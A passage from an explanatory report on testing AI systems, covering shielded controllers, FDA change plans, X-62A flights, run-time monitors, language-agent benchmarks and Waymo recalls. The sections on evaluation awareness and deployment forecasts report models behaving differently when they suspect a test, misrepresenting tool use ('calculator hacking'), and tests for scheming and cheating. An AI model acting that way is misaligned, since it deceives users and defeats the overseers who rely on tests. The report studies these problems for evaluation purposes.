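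Such limits are harder to set for a neural network, because its behaviour can change widely even when each of its million weights stays within a narrow range. Engineers can limit the outputs instead. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues let programs learn by trial and error while a separate program, the shield, replaced any action that could break a stated rule. One program controlled a simulated water tank that was not allowed to overflow or run dry. The shield's guarantee holds whatever the program learns, but it depends on the model of the tank that the researchers used to calculate the shield. If water could flow in faster than the model allows, the tank could overflow.

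### Change control plans for medical devices

The FDA lets makers of medical AI get some changes approved in advance. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan with its application. If the FDA authorises the device with the plan, the maker can carry out the listed changes later without applying again. The agency finalised its guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024 and issued the current version in August 2025 (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

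A predetermined change control plan has three parts, according to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a set of slides that explains the guidance. The first describes each planned change. The second sets out how the maker will collect data and retrain, test and release the device, and fixes the pass criteria beforehand. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together, compared with the unmodified device.

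The slides give the example of an imaging system that highlights possible tumours with the help of a drug. Its plan allows faster detection as long as accuracy stays above a set level. A retrained version that is 20% faster and equally accurate can go straight to hospitals, but a version for a different dose of the drug cannot, because the plan does not mention doses.

Fibresolve, a program that looks for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (lung scarring with no known cause) in chest scans, shows how a plan works in practice. The FDA authorised Fibresolve in 2024. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) reports the first update, which adds a second network that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. The plan required the new version to meet the original targets of a sensitivity above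 30% and a specificity (the share of patients without the disease whom it correctly clears) above 80%. The new version also had to be no more than 10 percentage points worse than the authorised one on either measure, allowing for statistical uncertainty.

Both versions were tested on the same 300 patients. Sensitivity rose from 41.0% with the old version to 44.6% with the new one, and specificity rose from 86.6% to 88.0%. The versions disagreed on about ten patients. Judging by the published figures, the new version was right about eight of them and the old version about two. The improvement is small, but the plan only required ruling out a serious loss of performance. The old version still handles patients whose lung capacity is unknown.

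The developers ran this comparison themselves, on scans collected between 2005 and 2018. Testing both versions on the same patients makes the comparison precise, but it cannot show whether both are now less accurate because of newer scanners or different patients. Testing each later version on those 300 patients would also increase the risk that the developers are fitting the program to them.

A plan cannot give a device a new intended use, and changing the plan generally requires a new submission. The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the maker can verify, so a general intention to retrain whenever it seems useful would not qualify. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* similarly criticizes the plans that the European Union may introduce for medical devices, because they cover only changes that the maker can foresee when it applies, and makers of novel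 AI often cannot foresee what they will need to change.

Few makers use the plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that 43 of the 794 AI devices the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had one. The share may be growing. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) found plans mentioned in 12 of 86 authorisations from April to June 2026.

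The guidance covers both automatic updates, or "continuous learning", and updates that people carry out, according to the National Law Review. But in November 2024 an FDA official said the agency had not authorised any adaptive AI device, Healthcare Dive reported. *AEGIS* still describes devices on the market as generally locked.

### Learned controllers on the X-62A

A test aircraft can change much faster than a medical device because a pilot on board can take over. The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 fighter that the US Air Force Test Pilot School modified so software can fly it. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used it to move learned controllers from the simulator into the air.

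In August 2020, an AI agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulated dogfight. In December 2022, agents from four developers flew the real aircraft. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", and doesn't give their size. The Air Force Research Laboratory says engineers then repeated a cycle of training an agent in simulation, flying it, updating it with the flight data and flying it again, sometimes within hours.

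Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 flights. In 2023, the agents fought mock dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The safety pilots never had to switch the AI off during the dogfights.

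There was too much new software to retest fully between flights. The laboratory credits the speed to the aircraft's safety trip system, which disconnects the experimental software if the aircraft exceeds set limits. Approval to fly therefore rested mainly on the trip system and the safety pilot, much less on any one version of the agent.

The flights are good evidence for this way of developing software, but weak evidence about how often an agent would fail. Even if one unchanged agent had flown dogfights on all 21 flights, the record would show only that a pilot has to step in on fewer than about 13% of flights.

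Other developers have since used the same route. Lockheed Martin trained an agent to evade missiles in two simulators, flew it on the X-62A and corrected its code after feedback from the school's students (The Aviationist, 2026). *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that in April 2026, agents used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept other aircraft 27 times in eight flights. *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (Kohler) describes a parallel programme that tested an outside company's agent, along with rules that keep the software within limits set by its users. By July, AI was also flying standard F-16s fitted with a conversion kit, and DARPA (2026) says that a pilot can return to human control with one switch.

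### Run-time monitors and fallback

A car with no attentive driver needs an automatic substitute for the safety pilot. A run-time monitor can fill this role by checking during operation whether the system is still inside its operating envelope and handing control to a simpler controller if it is not.

One kind of monitor detects unfamiliar inputs by measuring how far a network's internal response to an image lies from its responses to the training images. It raises an alarm when that distance exceeds a threshold. If engineers set the threshold so that 1% of ordinary images exceed it, a camera that takes ten images a second will cause a false alarm about every ten seconds. Requiring five unusual images in a row removes most false alarms but takes half a second. A car at 20 m/s travels 10 metres in that time.

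Such monitors also miss failures, because an image can look ordinary and still cause the network to make a mistake. The best monitor Zhang's team tested missed 45% of the crashes. Monitors can also raise false alarms, for example by flagging an unfamiliar advertising poster that has no effect on the driving.

Another kind of monitor ignores the images and checks whether a simple backup controller could still keep the system safe. It has to act while the backup can still succeed. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, flew a monitor of this kind on the X-62A in September 2024. Many times a second, it simulates what would happen if the aircraft began a level 180-degree turn immediately. The smallest margin h to any limit during that simulated turn determines a number λ between 0 and 1, which sets how much control the backup gets:

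λ = e^(−βh), or 1 if h is zero or less

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command

The constant β sets how late the monitor steps in. If h is the time left before the aircraft would cross a boundary and β is 0.5 per second, the backup has less than 1% of the control with 10 seconds left, 37% with 2 seconds left and all of it at zero. Many older monitors switch abruptly to the backup. Blending the backup's control with the pilot's lets the pilot fly along the edge of the permitted region for long periods.

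The monitor passed all 14 tests, in which a human pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and acceleration. The acceleration still exceeded its limit by fractions of a g, because the monitor's model of the aircraft's controls was too simple. Near the lowest permitted altitude, the monitor intervened earlier than necessary and the aircraft bobbed up and down. Singletary and colleagues could change how the monitor blends the commands to make it less cautious or reduce the bobbing, but reducing the bobbing this way would leave the pilot with less control.

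These flights did not test the monitor on a learned controller. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested a related monitor in simulation, where it kept an X-62A flown by a neural network from hitting another aircraft. A monitor has to cope with whatever the controller does, including things that no version has done yet, so it makes sense to test it with a controller designed to misbehave. The hypothetical flight test planned in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) includes flights with a scripted controller as well as with the neural network.

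The fallback also has to be safe. A level turn is usually harmless at altitude, but a car that brakes hard on a motorway because of a false alarm from its monitor may cause a crash.

### Trying a change on a live twin

A digital twin that closely follows the real system can be used to test a change just before it takes effect. The operator copies the twin's current state, applies the change to the copy, simulates the next few minutes or hours, and goes ahead only if the result is acceptable. This suits changes that depend on current conditions, which testers could not have known months earlier.

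Suppose the operator of a driverless shuttle wants to raise its top speed from 18 to 21 m/s. The digital twin uses a road friction estimate of 0.64 and predicts that the shuttle would stop in 45.6 metres at the new speed, within its 50-metre detection range. But the rain has become heavier since the last measurement, and the true friction is 0.50, so the shuttle needs 55.5 metres to stop at 21 m/s. It would have needed 42 metres at its old speed, so the change passed the test in the twin but makes the shuttle unsafe.

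The operator could guard against this by using the low end of the twin's friction estimate, which gives a limit of 20.7 m/s and rules out the change. That limit would still permit 20.5 m/s, which exceeds the real road's limit of 19.8 m/s. Widening the estimate's range as the data age helps, but beyond a certain age the operator should not use the twin to approve anything.

The operator should also keep comparing the twin's latest predictions with what then happens. *Test and Evaluation of AI/ML Enhanced Digital Twin* judged a satellite twin accurate enough to use once its remaining errors had settled within the measurement uncertainty. But a twin that met this standard can become inaccurate when conditions change, so a driving twin that passed last month may not predict well on a road that froze last night.

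The twin's copy of the software can also fall behind. If the shuttle is updated on Monday and the twin still runs the previous version on Tuesday, the twin will be testing software that the shuttle no longer uses.

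## Simulated users and workplaces for testing language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks by talking with people and operating software. An online shop might use one to look up orders, answer questions and issue refunds. Because the agent can make harmful mistakes, such as refunding the wrong order, testers give it copies of the shop's databases and tools, with a second language model playing the customer.

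### One task in a simulated shop

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of this kind from the customer-service software company Sierra. Its retail version has an invented shop with 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent has 15 tools, seven of which can change the database, and a written policy on matters such as returns. The test is closed-loop because a refund changes the database and the agent's replies affect what the customer writes next.

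In one task, the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The model playing her has instructions, hidden from the agent, to mention both requests together. If only one is possible, she wants whichever saves more money, but she also wants to know what each would save. The instructions also describe her as in debt, sad and very brief.

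The agent has to find her order and notice that the policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. It then looks up the cheaper products and works out that the return would save her $54.04 and the exchange $41.64. It should tell her both figures, get her agreement and issue the return.

When the conversation ends, a checker compares the database with the correct final version. The agent passes if the return is the only change and its messages contain "54.04" and "41.64", regardless of the other wording. Yao and co-authors point out that an agent can pass this check even if it breaks the shop's policy by issuing the return without asking Mei to confirm.

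Other tests recreate other workplaces. *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, a page from the AI-testing company Artificial Analysis, lists one that covers eight areas of business and also grades the final state of the databases. In another test, the agent looks for the cause of a computer failure in a saved snapshot, so its actions can't make the failure worse.

### Success on every repeat

A customer-service agent that handles a request correctly on Monday should also do so on Tuesday. Yao's team therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. If it succeeds in c of n runs, the estimate for that task is

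pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from c. Testers then average the result over all tasks. An agent that succeeds in six of eight runs has a pass^1 of 75%, but its pass^4 is 15/70, or 21%.

Two agents with the same average success rate can have very different pass^4 scores. An agent that always succeeds on half of the tasks and always fails on the rest scores 50%, while one with an even chance of success on every task scores about 6%. A shop could safely give the first agent the tasks it always handles, but the second agent has no such tasks.

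In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of the retail tasks in one attempt and on about 25% in all eight attempts. Leading models now routinely exceed 80% in one attempt on the older tests, according to Sierra's *τ-knowledge*. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) introduced a harder test with 97 banking tasks. The agent has to search 698 documents for the bank's rules and for some of the tools it needs. The best score at the test's release in March 2026 was 25.5%. When the researchers gave the agents the right documents, the best score was still only 39.7%, so searching was not the only difficulty.

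Sierra later reported that GPT-5.5 succeeded on 37.4% of the banking tasks in one attempt and on 20.6% in all four attempts. If every task had been equally hard for it, the four-attempt figure would have been about 2%, so the model must handle some tasks reliably and others hardly at all. Artificial Analysis now ranks Qwen3.8 Max first with 51.3%, ahead of Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%. With only 97 tasks, these differences are too small to show which model is better.

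The newest test in the family has an agent build a customer-service agent from a company's records. *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best builder, using Claude Opus 5, produced agents that passed 23.9% of the simulated conversations, compared with 82.2% for reference agents written by experts.

Agents fail some tasks because the test itself is faulty. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark*, a page on a site that ranks agents, reports known faults in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, such as wrong answers in the key. Sierra has since released corrections, but *J-tau* (2026), which describes a Japanese version, reports that some tasks are still impossible or have no single right answer.

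### An operating envelope without units

For an agent, the operating envelope includes the tasks it can handle, what it has permission to do, how long the tasks are and who the users are. A shop might declare limits like these:

| Aspect | Example of a limit |
|---|---|
| Type of task | Returns and exchanges, but not disputed payments |
| Permissions | May read any order, but may refund only up to $100 |
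| Length | Up to ten uses of a tool |
| Kind of user | Adults who write in English |

Permissions are the easiest of these to control. A shop cannot stop customers from making unusual requests, but it can build a refund tool that rejects any amount above $100, whatever the agent decides.

Task length is easy to measure, and small error rates compound over a long task. If an agent makes each tool call correctly 99% of the time and any error fails the task, it will complete 90% of tasks that need ten calls but only 72% of tasks that need 33, the most required by any banking task. An agent that notices and corrects its errors will do better.

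The type of task is much harder to map than a numeric condition such as visibility. A surrogate model can estimate the result at 40 metres of visibility from tests at 30 and 50. But there is no agreed measure of how similar returning a bottle is to disputing a payment, and success at one may be weak evidence of success at the other.

Requests can also interact. In one banking task, a customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit. An agent may handle each request correctly on its own but fail when it gets both, because the bank automatically rejects a higher limit while a dispute is pending. With 20 types of request, there are 380 ordered pairs to test, before counting the ways customers might phrase them.

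Users vary in ways that are just as hard to list. *CAST* (2026) describes a version of the test, τ-trait, that gives simulated users different personalities. The website of Barres, a co-author of several of these tests, lists another version for spoken conversations. In the telecom version, the customer also has tools, so the agent must guide the customer through repairing a phone. The agent's success depends partly on how well the customer follows instructions. *J-tau* reports that versions in five other languages relied mainly on machine translation, which made the conversations unnatural.

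### How simulated customers differ from people

Shi and colleagues checked 194 of their banking conversations and found only four in which the simulated customer made a mistake that could have prevented success. This shows that the simulated customer usually followed its instructions, but it can follow them perfectly and still behave unlike a person.

In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customers in 18 retail tasks. They recruited eight groups of about 40 people and one of 22. The agent, GPT-4o, had averaged a 50% success rate on these tasks with a simulated customer, and succeeded 45.2% of the time with the American participants.

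That overall difference is small, but the differences between some groups of speakers were larger. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap was 19 points. A single simulated customer would have given the same estimate for both groups. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

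The simulation also overestimated the agent's success on some tasks and underestimated it on others. On tasks where the agent had succeeded 60% of the time with the simulated customer, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with Americans. On tasks it had always failed with the simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. Some of this second difference is probably chance, because the researchers had run each task only five times with the simulated customer. A task with a true success rate of 20% would fail all five times about a third of the time.

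Changing the model that plays the customer can affect the score as much as changing the agent. On the full set of 115 retail tasks, the same agent scored 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study in which 451 people played the customers in all 165 retail and airline tasks, and 31 models then played the same roles. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models than with people. It succeeded less often with four models trained to imitate users, which the researchers attribute to those models' difficulty in following the instructions.

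Simulated customers tend to be too helpful. They often give names, email addresses and order numbers up front, while people wait for the agent to ask. Very short messages made up 29.0% of people's turns but 1.0% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people. When Zhou's team told a model to behave more like the people they had observed, some of its habits became more realistic, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

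People also disagreed with the automatic checker. They rated 70.6% of the conversations it had marked as failures as successful, and 33% of those it had marked as passes as unsuccessful or only partly successful. Neither the people nor the checker is always right. For example, a customer may be pleased with a refund that the shop's policy forbids.

The participants in both studies were playing assigned roles, which probably caused some of the failures. Seshadri's team examined 45 failed conversations with people and blamed the person for 28. A participant who forgets part of the instructions is counted as making an error, but real customers aren't given instructions. Each study also relied mainly on one agent, so neither shows whether simulated customers rank agents correctly, as robot simulators often do. Zhou and colleagues recommend having people repeat a smaller set of tasks, which would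 also let testers measure the simulator's error and correct for it.

### Agents that recognise a test

A language model can infer that it is in a test and change its behaviour for that reason. An automatic brake may respond differently to a computer-drawn pedestrian than to a real one, but not because it infers that it is being tested. A language model may behave better if it infers that it will be graded, or worse if it infers that its actions have no real consequences. Testers therefore cannot correct for the effect by always assuming that real behaviour is worse.

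*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models distinguish tests from real use. The researchers collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, and asked each model several questions about where each record came from. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three companies did better than its predecessors.

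These scores measure what models can recognise when asked, not how often they consider the question unprompted. The style of the model that wrote the replies also affected the answers. For example, records of real use of Claude models looked less like tests to every model.

System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, give some evidence that models recognise tests without being asked. Li's team cite the card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the share of tests where the model mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic withheld the full results of tests involving blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. According to a passage quoted by Willison (2025), the model had often remarked that it was in a test, and Anthropic did not trust that it would behave the same way in a real case.

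A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model's internal activity showed signs that it suspected a test in about 29% of conversations in the main set of behavioural tests. In its card for Mythos 5, Anthropic calls the rate significant and the suspicion "not always verbalized". These results come from different tests and methods, so they do not show a trend.

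*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess whether a leading model was misaligned, because the model so often mentioned being tested that the results would have been unreliable.

Recognising a test does not always change what a model does. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which a model's remarks about being tested had little effect on its behaviour. Li's team, however, cite experiments in which models' safety-related behaviour changed when researchers altered the internal signals associated with recognising a test. Testers have to measure the effect for each model, and can reduce it most directly by making the test resemble real use.

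### Tests built from real conversations

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI simulated deployment using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. The users had allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and software first removed identifying information. The researchers cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had a model write the next reply. Another model then checked the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about having used a tool.

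To see whether these tests were recognisable, the team asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as tests or real use. They also measured how often the model, while working, reasoned about how someone might be overseeing or grading it:

| Source of conversations | Classified as a test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.12% |
| Rebuilt from real use | 5.12% | 0.076% |
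| Tests for hidden scheming | 99.99% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench, a programming test | 100% | 29.06% |

Rebuilt conversations still contain replies by an older model. Li and colleagues found that regenerating up to nine of the latest messages did not remove the influence of the original model's style. The method also simulates only one reply, so it may miss problems that develop as the user and the new model respond to each other.

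Tools are harder to simulate, because an agent may need files or websites that have changed since the original conversation. Connecting an unreleased model to live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams's team instead had GPT-5.4 generate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 records of OpenAI staff working with the company's programming agent, Codex.

Another copy of GPT-5.4 then compared real and simulated sessions and judged which were real. At first it chose the simulated session only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, after the researchers gave the tool simulator the original session, a copy of the code, examples of past responses and read-only access to online services. Because the judge and the simulator were the same model, the judge may have missed faults that a different model or a person would notice.

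Outside researchers rarely have access to a company's conversations. Williams and colleagues repeated the method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The misbehaviour rates estimated from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those estimated from recent private data. The WildChat estimates are accurate enough to identify common problems, but not to detect a small improvement.

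### Forecasts checked after release

OpenAI could check its forecasts by measuring the same kinds of misbehaviour in real use after each release. The team finalised its GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the measurements, although it had updated the method after the model's release. It made the forecasts for earlier models retrospectively.

The worst GPT-5.4 forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of the error to differences between the test software and the real service. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the forecasts were on average no better than assuming that the previous model's rates would stay the same.

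Simulation still can't reliably find very rare failures, since a million simulated conversations would probably miss a disaster that happens once in ten million. The sample also left out business customers and conversations with attached files, where different problems may occur.

The forecasts were most useful when behaviour changed substantially. Across the releases, they correctly predicted whether misbehaviour would become more or less common in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate changed by at least half. OpenAI's usual tests, which use deliberately difficult prompts, were right in seven of those cases, about as often as chance. The forecast rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

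The method also detected a new kind of misbehaviour, calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. An automated search of simulated replies found it, but the researchers ran this test after they already knew about the problem, so it is weaker evidence than finding it before release. For GPT-5.4, they predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in more than about three of every 100,000 replies, and their search of real conversations found none.

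## How Waymo's operating envelope was opened and narrowed, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI could check its forecasts against what its models did after release. Outsiders can make a rougher check on Waymo's robotaxis, because US rules require a company to tell NHTSA about the problem behind every recall. Between November 2025 and November 2026, Waymo opened freeways to its passengers, closed them, reopened them and closed them again. It also issued recalls over how its robotaxis behaved around floodwater and around stopped school buses.

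### Freeway rides and roadworks

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). These rides eventually covered five of its operating areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). This enlarged the cars' operational design domain (ODD).

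The first roadworks failures that Waymo reported happened the following April. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), one car in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks on April 11, and five more did so on April 19. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its cars' awareness of closures and their response to them.

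On May 18, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones that closed off a lane and entered active roadworks. According to Waymo's report, the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, failed to recognise the roadworks, or both. A passenger in one of the cars told The Washington Times (2026) that the lanes were all merging as the car approached.

Twelve of these 13 entries happened on two days. Cars running the same software are likely to make the same mistake in the same place, so the 13 entries probably reveal only a few separate weaknesses. Likewise, a hundred cars correctly passing one set of cones is closer to one successful test than to a hundred.

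Waymo stopped freeway driving again on May 19 and decided on June 8 to recall 3,871 vehicles. The new software was meant to recognise roadworks better, give them priority over other hazards and slow the car when it might already be in them. Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars away from planned roadworks and let remote staff do more to help cars that entered them. Freeway driving resumed on June 25, and public rides began to return on July 29, starting in Phoenix.

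### The second withdrawal

The new recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On November 5, three cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter). The next day, a car on Interstate 280 tried to overtake police who were deliberately slowing traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

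California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11. It called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering places where people were working, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. The department said this had continued despite the restrictions and corrections that followed the May incidents. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", but stopped driverless freeway trips across the country. It still tests on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel.

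On November 19, Waymo filed recall 26E086, which covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole driverless fleet. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents and was still working on a remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). A second recall filed that day followed a collision at a junction, where a car had obeyed a police officer's directions before something temporarily blocked the officer. Waymo had finished the software update for this fault on November 6.

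The closed-lane incidents show that the approved domain was larger than the operating envelope. The closed lanes were presumably outside the ODD, since no car should drive in them, but an ODD that includes freeways will contain closures, and the cars could not reliably recognise them. Tests at and beyond the edge of the ODD, which the new UN rules allow authorities to run, are meant to check this ability.

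Calculating a failure rate from the 24 incidents would require knowing how many closures the cars handled correctly, which these figures do not include. None of the 11 autumn incidents involved a collision, but 11 is too few to show that entering a closed lane is harmless. Even if all 11 were independent, they would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 24% of such entries end in a collision.

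### A flooded road

Waymo published its simulated clip of a flooded cul-de-sac in February 2026. On April 20, an unoccupied Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going.

The fault affected higher-speed roads, where a car might slow for floodwater but not stop. The clip shows that Waymo could generate a flooded street, but not whether it had tested its software on a flooded higher-speed road. A generated video also doesn't give a reliable water depth, which testers need to decide whether the car should have stopped.

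Waymo narrowed the ODD on the day of the incident, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads when they were likely to flood. It then recalled 3,791 vehicles while it worked on a permanent remedy. Narrowing the ODD was much faster than correcting the software, which took about four weeks for the May roadworks. But the narrower ODD relies on predicting where floods will be, and it doesn't make the car any better at dealing with a flood it meets unexpectedly.

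### School buses before and after the fix

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the school-bus problem began with a software release dated August 20, 2025, which changed how Waymo's software predicted other road users' behaviour. American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends a stop sign on an arm. Waymo's software also had a feature to keep its cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. After the release, a car that had stopped for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on while the arm was still out.

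The older feature had not caused this behaviour before, so a test of the new predictions alone could easily have missed it. Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on September 22. After "successful validation", in the words of its report, the company installed a correction on all affected cars between November 5 and 17. It filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions linked to the fault.

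Waymo's cars continued to pass school buses illegally. Austin's school district reported another violation on December 1, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*. On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 into 2,895 vehicles to assess whether the software fix was adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA had counted happened after November 17, 2025, the date Waymo gave for completing the fix. Waymo replied that it had greatly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

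The fix may have reduced illegal passes even if most of them happened after it, because the period after it was much longer. Suppose cars illegally passed six buses a month for two months before the fix, and two a month for nine school months afterwards. That makes 12 incidents before and 18 after, so 60% happened after the fix even though it cut the monthly rate by two-thirds. To measure the fix's effect, NHTSA needs the number of buses the cars encountered in each period. It had already asked Waymo for encounter counts in December 2025.

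Some later incidents may also have had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the NTSB, the US accident investigator, describes one on January 12, 2026. A Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car passed the bus, as did five other vehicles. A simulation in which the remote assistant always answers correctly would have missed this failure.

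### The crash record

Waymo says its cars had 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same areas, over its driverless miles to the end of June 2026. When Waymo announced the school-bus recall, its safety chief, Mauricio Peña, also cited twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, according to Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses*.

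This record is compatible with the recalls because it is based on crashes, and a car that drives through roadworks without hitting anything adds miles but no crashes. The June figures also end before the autumn incidents, and most of the driving was on city streets.

Such an average can also hide a weakness in one condition. If Waymo's cars had caused two more serious crashes, both at freeway roadworks, the total would have been about 5, compared with the 58 expected of human drivers, and the reduction would still have been about 91%. The record is good evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers in their usual conditions, but it cannot show that every part of the ODD belongs in the envelope.

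### Three explanations for a missed failure

Waymo wrote in February that its software drives billions of miles in virtual worlds and masters complex situations there long before it meets them on public roads. But the reports on the school-bus, flood and June freeway recalls do not mention simulation, so they leave open why pre-release tests did not prevent these failures.

If the tests missed a failure, the scenario may have been missing, the simulation may have been unrealistic, or the test may have scored the result wrongly. Engineers can often tell which by looking for the closest match in their scenario library and running it with the software version that failed:

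| Explanation | What engineers would find | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Missing scenario | The library has no close match | Add the scenario and search for variations |
| Unrealistic simulation | The simulated car stays out of the closed lane | Correct the simulator and repeat earlier tests |
| Wrong score | The simulated car enters the lane and passes the test | Correct the pass criterion and rescore earlier runs |

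A scenario library might include roadworks but have no case where cones close one lane while traffic merges in the next. Engineers could build such cases from recorded drives and notices of planned closures, then vary the signs, cones and traffic. But if the simulator always places cones in neat rows, and real rows have gaps wide enough for a car, more such scenarios would not help. Engineers would have to measure real roadworks and change the simulated ones to match.

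A scoring error is the easiest kind to correct. A test that checks only for collisions would pass a car that drove at speed through an empty work zone. If engineers had saved the car's path, they could change the criterion and rescore the old runs without rerunning the simulations. They would then have to correct the driving software, and might find that earlier versions had failed too.

The recall reports contain a few clues. The car on the flooded road detected the water, so unrealistic images are a less likely explanation. The scenario may have been missing, or a test may have required the car only to slow down. In the school-bus case, the cars stopped correctly but moved off too early. They would have passed a test that ended at the stop. The Phoenix cars did not recognise the closure signs, which fits a missing scenario or unrealistic signs. Any of the three explanations could fit the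 Bay Area incidents.

Alternatively, Waymo may have found some of these failures in testing and judged them rare enough to accept. In that case, the mistake would lie in its exposure model or its decision to release the software, and a better simulator would not have prevented it.

NHTSA has asked for the evidence that would help settle this in the school-bus case. Its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) required Waymo to describe every related test and simulation, including the dates, measures, pass criteria and findings, and to supply the documents. Regulators could ask for the same after any recall, and also for the results of running the failed software in the maker's simulator.

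### Evidence for reopening the freeways

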